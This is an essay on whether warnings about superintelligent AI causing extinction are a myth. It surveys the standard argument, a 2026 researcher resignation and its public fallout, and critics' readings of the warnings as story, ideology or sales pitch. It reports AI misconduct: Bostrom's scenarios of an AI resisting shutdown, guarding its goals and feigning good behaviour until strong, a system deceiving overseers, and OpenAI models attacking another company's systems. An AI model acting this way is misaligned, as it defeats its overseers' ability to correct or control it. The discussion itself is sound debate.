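# Is the danger of superintelligent AI a myth? The critique and the replies

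## What the warnings say and how the dispute reached the public

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. For about sixty years, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that building one could go very badly for everybody. The most drastic version of this argument, made publicly as an extinction warning, is that advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently take control from them. Many critics call this claim a myth. Some of the people who make it work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which makes some listeners take it more seriously and others suspicious.

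The dispute stayed among specialists for most of its history. It reached the public in September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted his reasons on X.

### The terms and the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary, however. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses "AGI" for a system that exceeds people in virtually any intellectual domain, which many other writers call superintelligence. As a result, two people can seem to disagree about what is coming when they are only using the term differently.

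Misalignment is a gap between what a system is disposed to do and what its developers or users intend. Even a chatbot that flatters people when its developers wanted honest answers is misaligned.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that no lab had announced a working version, though Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) were already using AI to automate parts of model development.

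P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People use "doom" for different scenarios, so two researchers who both answer "20 percent" may be thinking of different disasters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several: terrorists designing biological weapons with AI's help, a system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow.

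The standard argument for an extinction warning runs in four steps:

1. Machines pass human ability.
2. They speed up their own improvement.
3. Their aims differ from ours.
4. We cannot correct them.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the first two steps in their familiar form in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. However, this depends on successive improvements not becoming harder so quickly that the process stalls.

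The third step owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom combined two claims. The first is that ability and aims can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything, including something pointless. The second is that almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to do the same few things: stay switched on, keep its goals from being changed, improve its own abilities and gather resources. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the planet into paperclips. It does not hate people, but they are in its way. Bostrom also argued that such a system would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which would make tests of its good behaviour hard to trust.

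Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give the bluntest version of the fourth step in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and they find out afterward what they have made. People can learn from the failures of ordinary technology, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares above 95 percent, and both want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research.

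Few others are so sure. Someone who accepts the first three steps as real possibilities can still think that engineers will notice a misaligned system in time, or can build one that accepts correction, and so arrive at a much lower probability. A critic needs to refute only one step to defeat the argument in this form, and critics do not all choose the same one.

### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called on the world to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, along with dangers to whole societies like pandemics and nuclear war.

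The names on the statement mattered more than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the notable signatories by group. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading labs, all signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard text on reinforcement learning. Other signatories included AI professors at Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology.

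Both sides of the myth dispute use that list. It includes many academics with no AI product to sell, which counts against the idea that the industry invented the worry, but also the chief executives of the firms with the most to sell. Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* commits a person to rather little, since its one sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. The organisers wanted it short, and they explain on its web page that they hoped to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

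### September 2026

Insiders had gone public before. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and more than a thousand employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately.

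On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote; they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" (quoted by NDTV) and thought no private company should be launching it from its own Slack.

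The line that drew the most attention was Coxon's claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that senior people, if anything, toned their fears down for the press and voiced them in private.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told CNN that his fear was of AI making itself more intelligent, which is Good's second step. He was not talking about the chatbots people use now. As for his motive, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

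Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied an hour and twenty-three minutes after that post, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His personal estimate of the chance was above 10 percent within the next decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, his warning is harder to dismiss as a grievance than a resignation letter is.

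Others voiced support within a day or two. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there thought the same. Not all of them endorsed the extinction claim itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but that he saw a number of ways for AI to go poorly.

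Warnings from two better-known researchers carried more weight. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to turn out safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His change of mind is more informative than a committed pessimist repeating an old view, although he announced it while taking up a safety role at OpenAI.

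Critics rejected the warning just as quickly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had named no dangerous project, shared no emails and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the warning "vagueposting". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed it as "fear of data centers, fear of change" in "one well-written tweet". The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) notes that the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic at the time and was moving its classified work to other suppliers. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described himself as the "Hoax Buster".

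By then Coxon's thread had passed 150 million views, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, finds that the argument had not obviously changed. But public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it a bad idea to build them quickly. Lichtenberg also uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

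### Who stands where

The people who warn about superintelligent AI disagree with each other more than their critics tend to suppose. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of doom, while Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may or may not mean extinction. The remedies they propose also differ. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, several lab executives have asked for a slower pace while continuing to build, and Coxon wants researchers to think hard about whether to keep working at the labs.

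Critics on the left usually dismiss the warnings as corporate storytelling. Seymour, in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but argues that their warnings still advertise the product as supremely important. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people fit to keep it safe. The science writer Philip Ball makes a related case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. But the left is split. On the day Coxon resigned, Jacobin itself published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely treats the existential risks as real and the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing them. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

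Critics on the right and in business see the warnings as fearmongering. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts thought the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, calls the risks overblown. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His view that the warnings are ruinous for business contradicts Seymour's argument, from the left, that they are good for it. Here too, opinion does not strictly follow party lines,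 and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

The remaining camp thinks the idea is technically unfounded, regardless of who profits from it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group at Georgia Tech, disputes the second step, that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. The psychologist Steven Pinker had already expressed scepticism in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined and instead argued against Alexander in an essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport considers superintelligence a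 fairy tale but still wants the government to intervene in the labs, because he thinks that people willing to risk a catastrophe for the sake of a fairy tale are too strange to be relied on.

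## What it means to call a warning a myth

When Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, he means that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build it. Other critics use similar words and mean something else, and some of what they mean could be true even if superintelligence arrived next year. The literary critic Northrop Frye complained that people use "myth" in so many contexts that anyone discussing it must first say which one he has chosen. Philip Ball quotes the complaint in Literary Hub's *Why are we still making myths?* Three senses matter in the dispute about AI:

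- Myth as falsehood: a widely held false belief.
- Myth as inherited story: a narrative with a traditional shape.
- Myth as ideology: an account that makes someone's interests look like facts of nature.

### Falsehood, story and ideology

In everyday use, calling a warning a myth means that it is false. That sense is awkward to apply to a claim about the future, which nobody can yet check against what happened. In practice, critics usually make the weaker claim that nobody has good reason to expect the event. Trump's word "hoax" is a much stronger charge, because it implies that someone is spreading the warning while knowing it is false.

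A critic can show that a warning is an inherited story by comparing its plot with older ones. Ball made such comparisons in an earlier book, *The Modern Myths*, which covers Robinson Crusoe, Frankenstein, Jekyll and Hyde, Dracula and the Martian invaders. The *Review of The Modern Myths* (2023) describes the book as old-fashioned literary anatomy, not a critique of ideology. However, a familiar plot can also describe real events. Napoleon's and Hitler's invasions of Russia both followed the pattern of pride and ruin found in Greek tragedy.

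The ideological sense goes back to the French critic Roland Barthes's *Myth Today* (1984), the English version of an essay from 1957. Barthes describes a Paris-Match cover he saw at the barber's, which shows a young Black soldier in French uniform saluting. Together, the picture and its literal meaning convey a second message, that France is a great empire and that all its subjects serve it faithfully, whatever their colour. Barthes writes that myth "transforms history into nature". The photograph is real, but it leaves out how France came to have colonies and colonial soldiers, so the empire seems as natural as the salute.

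A myth in this sense can consist entirely of true statements. In another of Barthes's examples, the newspaper France-Soir announced in a huge summer headline that vegetable prices had started to fall. Prices really were falling, but the headline gave the impression that the government had brought them down. The paper admitted in small type below that vegetables were in season.

O'Sullivan's complaint about prophets who present superintelligence as inevitable has the same form. A few firms decide to build something and then talk about its arrival as if it were outside anyone's control. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) similarly argues that when people say an AI system "decided" something, they draw attention away from the companies and public authorities that programmed or bought it.

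This charge fits some warnings much better than others. An executive who says that superintelligence is coming whether we like it or not does present a business decision as a fact of nature. Coxon did nearly the reverse when he named two companies and accused them of gambling. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their book's title with "if", and they demand a ban, which would make no sense if they thought nobody could stop superintelligence.

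In *From Here to Banality*, the Canadian communication scholar Vincent Mosco (2002) treats myths about technology as "living transcendent stories" and not only as false statements. In 1858 the British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph as a force for peace and harmony throughout the world. Enthusiasts later promised that radio, and then television, would bring world peace. By the early 1970s a Washington think tank was recommending cable television as a cure for urban riots. Each generation forgot that the previous one had said the same about an older technology. Some people also found the story useful. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT wrote an open letter to the Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, that used talk of a new digital age to promote making other nations deregulate their telecommunications.

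Most of Mosco's examples are promises, and most of the promises failed. But the machines themselves were important. He points out that electricity became most powerful after people stopped marvelling at it.

Mosco later wrote that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". The Institute for the Future's review, *The Digital Sublime*, traces this formula to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2017) use it to argue that scholars should explain beliefs about technology by the same kinds of cause, whether the beliefs are true or false. They went through *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to 1975 and closely read about a hundred articles from each.

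Natale and Ballatore found that writers constantly described machines in human terms. In 1971 New Scientist announced a Japanese robot with "real feeling", by which it meant a sense of touch. When results disappointed, writers promised better ones in the future. One was confident in 1964 that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. Sceptics were there almost from the start, and Natale and Ballatore argue that their quarrels with the enthusiasts brought the subject more coverage and helped to keep it alive. That would make Ball's essays part of the myth too.

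Calling a warning a myth does not show whether a thinking machine is possible. Ballatore and Natale's *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (2023) describes the history of that idea as a series of failures and revivals, and a critic can reasonably cite the failures as grounds for doubting the next prediction. But some predictions came true later than expected. In 1973 New Scientist conceded that a computer able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

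### Ball's argument

Ball published two essays on the subject within a month of Coxon's resignation. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, responded in The New World on September 14, and his longer essay in Prospect followed on October 7. He does not number his premises, but together the essays make this argument:

1. The warnings repeat an old story about intelligent machines.
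2. Their central idea is confused.
3. The AI industry spreads them and gains from them.
4. They do harm by displacing other concerns.

Therefore we should not treat them as forecasts.

To support the first premise, Ball points to a long history of stories about intelligent machines, which he thinks the industry has exploited. He also quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, who says talk of extinction taps into "very primal fears".

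In The New World, Ball attacks a confusion about who is acting. Reporters wrote that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who notes that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, that engineers had accidentally left it a route to the internet, and that they could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This objection is narrower than Newport's. Someone could accept all of it and still be worried, because the warnings are partly about engineers who don't pay attention.

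Ball suggests that alarm may become a kind of salesmanship for the industry. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, is harsher, arguing that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype cycle and serve the sector's need for investment. Ball also cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, for the idea that talk of existential threats is a convenient smokescreen, intended or not, for fraud, child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert democracy. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI weapons to the list.

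Ball does not accuse the warners of lying. He thinks that Coxon left Anthropic because he was truly worried and that Hubinger spoke in good faith. In Prospect, Ball explains how sincere people could spread a myth. He says technology companies have promoted the idea of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. "Myth" in that passage refers to the genius of the inventors, not to human extinction. Showing that AI researchers mean what they say therefore does not answer Ball.

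Only the second premise is about whether the warnings are right. A story can be old, profitable and distracting and still be true. The fourth premise also depends on whether the warnings are right, because the likelihood of extinction partly determines whether it is taking attention from something more important.

The conclusion is more defensible if it means that the people giving the warnings have not supplied what a forecast needs. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at 10 percent. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon brought up the Hugging Face attack, an example Ball says he could have given without inside knowledge. That is a fair criticism of a post on X and a television interview, but it does not apply to Bostrom, who devoted a book to the reasoning.

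Ball says the real counter-argument is about how the claims are framed, not how probable they are. But much of the disagreement seems to be about probabilities. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. They then examined 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each matching an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

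LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of AI and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues may be missing other sources of disagreement, because discussion on the podcast tends to be technical and their method captures only the reasons people give in public. Still, a better framing would not settle whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right about recovery.

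### Debunking a belief

Ball's third premise invites the bad argument that this belief is false because the industry profits from it. Philosophers call inferring that a claim is false from where it came from the genetic fallacy. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, whose views on alienation some people have traced to a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they are right about the disease, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find fault with Marx's reasons.

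There is a better argument that looks similar. If you learn that a man formed a belief by flipping a coin, you know that he is not justified in holding it, although it may happen to be true. Kahane calls this kind of reasoning a debunking argument and gives its general form:

1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.

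Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

This conclusion does not make the belief false or the opposite belief justified. The causal premise is also harder to establish than it looks. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that this is no objection to relativity. The suspect cause has to leave no room for good reasons. Even then, a person who first believed something for a bad reason may have found good ones since.

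The argument against the extinction warnings would be that AI researchers believe in the danger because the belief flatters and enriches them, and that a belief held for those reasons is no more likely to be true. The second premise is easy to grant, but the first is harder to accept. I. J. Good was writing in 1965, long before there were AI companies like today's, and Bostrom's book came out the year before OpenAI began. Vanity could influence people who had no money at stake, but it does not explain well why scholars of pandemics and climate signed the 2023 statement, since they had not invented the technology.

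The debunking argument has more force against numerical estimates than against Good's reasoning, which anyone can check step by step. Kahane observes that debunking matters most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Ball suspects that Hubinger's 10 percent is a feeling. If so, the mood in Hubinger's office may have strongly influenced it, and an outsider has no way to tell whether it did.

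Kahane also points out that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. A slowdown would leave Huang with unsold chips, and Sacks and Michael had their own interests when they dismissed the warnings. Other motives are not financial. Few people want to believe they may die within ten years, and a writer known for criticizing hype has a reputation to maintain.

Reassurance can be ideological too. Barthes admitted that the left had myths of its own, though he found them few and clumsy. Koçak and colleagues list as one of LeCun's premises the claim that throughout history countermeasures have emerged whenever there was a technological breakthrough. This makes history look like a natural process, when in fact people have to pay for countermeasures and build them, often after an accident.

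That does not make the two sides equally suspect. A debunker has to show in each case that the interest produced the belief, not just that the interest exists.

### Three earlier warnings

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" that go on exploding for days, war destroys the great cities, and the survivors found a world government. The plot, in which a purified world follows the destruction of a wicked one, is very old. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. He later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells had given him an idea of what a chain reaction could lead to.

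A critic who called atomic bombs a myth in 1933 would have been right that the idea came from a story, and would have had Rutherford's support. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Wells's novel drew Szilard's attention to the possibility, and he then found separate reasons for it. He did not treat the novel as evidence about physics, and it wasn't. This is exactly the kind of case in which Kahane says a debunking argument does not work. However, Wells also wrote about time travel and invisible men. His success with the bomb shows that a warning can begin as fiction and come true, but it gives no reason to expect that the next one will.

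In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people that decade, in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and elsewhere, but far fewer than he had predicted. World food production grew faster than population, largely because farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich's defenders cannot easily credit his warning with preventing the deaths, because he had written that they would come despite any crash programme, and Indian farmers were already growing the new wheat.

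Ehrlich was a credentialed scientist with no industry behind him and no commercial motive, but he was still wrong. His warning was a myth in the plainest sense, a widely held belief that was false. It also did harm, because fear of overpopulation helped to justify the forced sterilisations in India in the mid-1970s.

The public's reaction to a warning is also a poor guide to whether it is a myth. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, but according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), hardly anyone else took notice. Twentieth-century writers, by contrast, discussed "peak oil" with real anxiety. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. That is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's dates less, but as Shariatmadari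 adds, someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

The year-2000 computer bug is harder to classify. To save memory, programmers stored years as two digits, so many systems would confuse 2000 with 1900. Tapia (2000), in *Y2K*, found predictions ranging from something like a bad snowstorm to an extinction-level event. *'Party Over, Oops, Out of Time'* links the panic in the United States to fantasies of crisis and redemption, which makes it an inherited story. The consultants who sold repairs certainly had an interest in the alarm. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

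Sceptics point out that countries that spent far less on Y2K repairs also had few problems. Engineers reply that those countries relied less on computers and often ran software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Nobody can rerun the date without the repairs, so people will keep disputing how much damage the repairs prevented. Both sides accept that the bug existed, because programmers could set the clock forward on a test machine and watch what failed, but nobody had a comparable test for the extinction-level version of the warning.

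## Whether the warnings retell old stories

Ball's first premise, that the warnings repeat an old story about intelligent machines, is easy to support in a loose sense. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* (2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, likewise calls fears of runaway AI "permutations on one of the oldest myths in history", in which people play God with their technologies and lose control of the result. But the old stories differ a good deal, and some are much closer to Bostrom's argument than others.

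### Golems, brooms and robots

In Jewish legend, a golem is a servant that a rabbi makes out of clay and brings to life with holy words. In a version Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows every day, and its owner can turn it back into clay only by rubbing out a letter on its forehead. One careless owner let his golem grow until he could no longer reach the letter. He told it to pull off his boots, erased the letter when it bent down, and died under the falling clay. This is recognisably a story about waiting too long to use an off switch. However, the golem has no aims of its own and never disobeys, and it is dangerous only because it grows too big.

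Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) is the closest of the old stories to misalignment. An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out, then forgets the word that stops it. When he chops the broom in half, both halves keep fetching water. The broom bears him no ill will and is doing what he told it to do, but it nearly drowns him. The master comes home in time to stop it, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a case where no one could stop the AI.

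Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the story many people think of first, is a poor match for the warnings. The creature kills because people, beginning with its maker, have treated it cruelly, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine has no grievance. A closer match is the episode in which Victor Frankenstein agrees to make the creature a mate, then destroys her unfinished because he fears that the pair's descendants could endanger the whole human species.

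In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", a company mass-produces artificial workers, governments buy them as soldiers, and the robots kill everybody except one builder. The managers keep selling robots even after they see the danger, and one of them blames the demand. This resembles Coxon's account of labs in a race. But Čapek's robots rebel because a scientist has secretly made them more like people, and they have come to resent their masters. Critics complain that the warnings give machines a human urge to dominate. That complaint fits *R.U.R.* and the *Terminator* films, but not the story of the broom.

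### Upheaval and then paradise

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made a more careful comparison. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, beside the popular books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He calls the modern belief "Apocalyptic AI" and finds the same features in both sets of writings:

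1. **A divided world.** In the ancient texts good is at war with evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, and think the mind is valuable and the body holds it back.
2. **Alienation.** The faithful suffer because evil is winning. What distresses Moravec and Kurzweil is that people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.
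3. **A new world.** God will replace this world with a kingdom free of evil. Moravec expects machine minds to spread across space in a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil writes of the universe "waking up".
4. **New bodies.** Sinful people cannot live in the kingdom as they are, so God gives them glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines and live for ever. They even expect to bring back the dead, by simulating them in enough detail.

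The ancient writers were also certain of the outcome because they relied on God's plan. Kurzweil is certain because he relies on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the timetables are similar. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on Earth and then ends biological life.

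Moravec was not a Christian, but his 1999 book *Robot* is full of biblical allusions. Geraci says in a 2026 podcast interview, *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells*, that he thinks Moravec put them there on purpose. Geraci also uses Japan to show that engineers and the public can imagine robots differently. In Shinto, manufactured things can have sacred power, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the robots.

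This comparison is convincing for Kurzweil, but much less so for people who warn of extinction. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from his 2022 book, Geraci describes apocalyptic believers as "fundamentally optimistic", because they expect a better world to follow this one. He says films in which the world simply ends are "eschatological", meaning about the end of time, and that people are wrong to call them apocalyptic. By that definition, a warning that everybody will die and nothing better will follow is not apocalyptic either. Palladium rejects the comparison with Christian millenarian movements on similar grounds.

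Some critics reply that the warnings still imply a paradise. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares do not want people to give up superintelligence for good, because they think humanity needs a controllable one to reach utopia. This reading has some support, since Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and only later came to fear it. But we can't judge whether his fears are reasonable by whether he has kept some of his old hopes.

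Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, fits the warnings to a six-stage template: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the technologist who solves the alignment problem. But to fill all six stages, Thelot has to combine the hopes of people like Kurzweil with the fears of people like Yudkowsky. The template is also loose enough to fit real dangers. Thelot's own secular example of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to practise changing its orbit. Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings are less a concern for policy than an expression of ancient anxieties. This is the genetic fallacy, and the same reasoning would equally dismiss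 NASA's work on asteroids.

Geraci is more cautious. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), he wrote that the religious parallels are a reason to doubt Moravec's predictions, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he granted that Moravec and Kurzweil can point to measured progress in computing, which is better evidence than a religious vision. He still doubted their predictions, partly because nobody can keep up exponential growth for long. He also thought the leap from robots that navigate warehouses and software that suggests email replies to godlike machines was too great. His point about growth still holds, but his examples of what AI could do are now badly out of date.

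### Butler, Turing and Wiener

The warnings also descend from writers who made arguments as well as telling stories. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* begins with the lever, the wedge and the pulley, which Butler treats as primitive forms of mechanical life. He argued that machines were evolving as Darwin had said animals did, but faster, with people doing the breeding. He admitted that machines could not yet reproduce on their own, although they already helped to make other machines. He thought that in time machines would be to us what we are to horses and dogs, and that they would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed and repair them. He still proposed declaring war on them at once.

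Butler reused the letter in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant. His argument depends heavily on a weak analogy with animals. Owners of steam engines kept the designs that served them and scrapped the rest, so there was little reason to expect that engines would evolve to rule their owners. Butler also wasn't predicting human extinction, since the machines he describes need people.

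Alan Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He argued that if machines could learn from experience, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel. His argument does not depend on the novel, but he did not explain why machines that could outthink us would also take control. Bostrom later tried to explain this by claiming that almost any aim leads to the same few steps.

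The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, made a more detailed argument. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Science, 1960) discusses a real checkers program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it, then imagines a machine that learns to direct a war by playing war games. Somebody has to write down what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. People may also be unable to step in, because the machine acts too fast for them to see the mistake before the damage is done.

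Wiener illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, and he later called a book *God and Golem, Inc.* But his argument does not depend on such stories, so its similarity to the plot of a Goethe poem is not an objection to it. The argument has three premises: the machine pursues a target, the target is not quite what we want, and we cannot correct the machine in time. A critic could raise a real objection by replying that generals would write better rules, or would let the machine advise them without giving it command.

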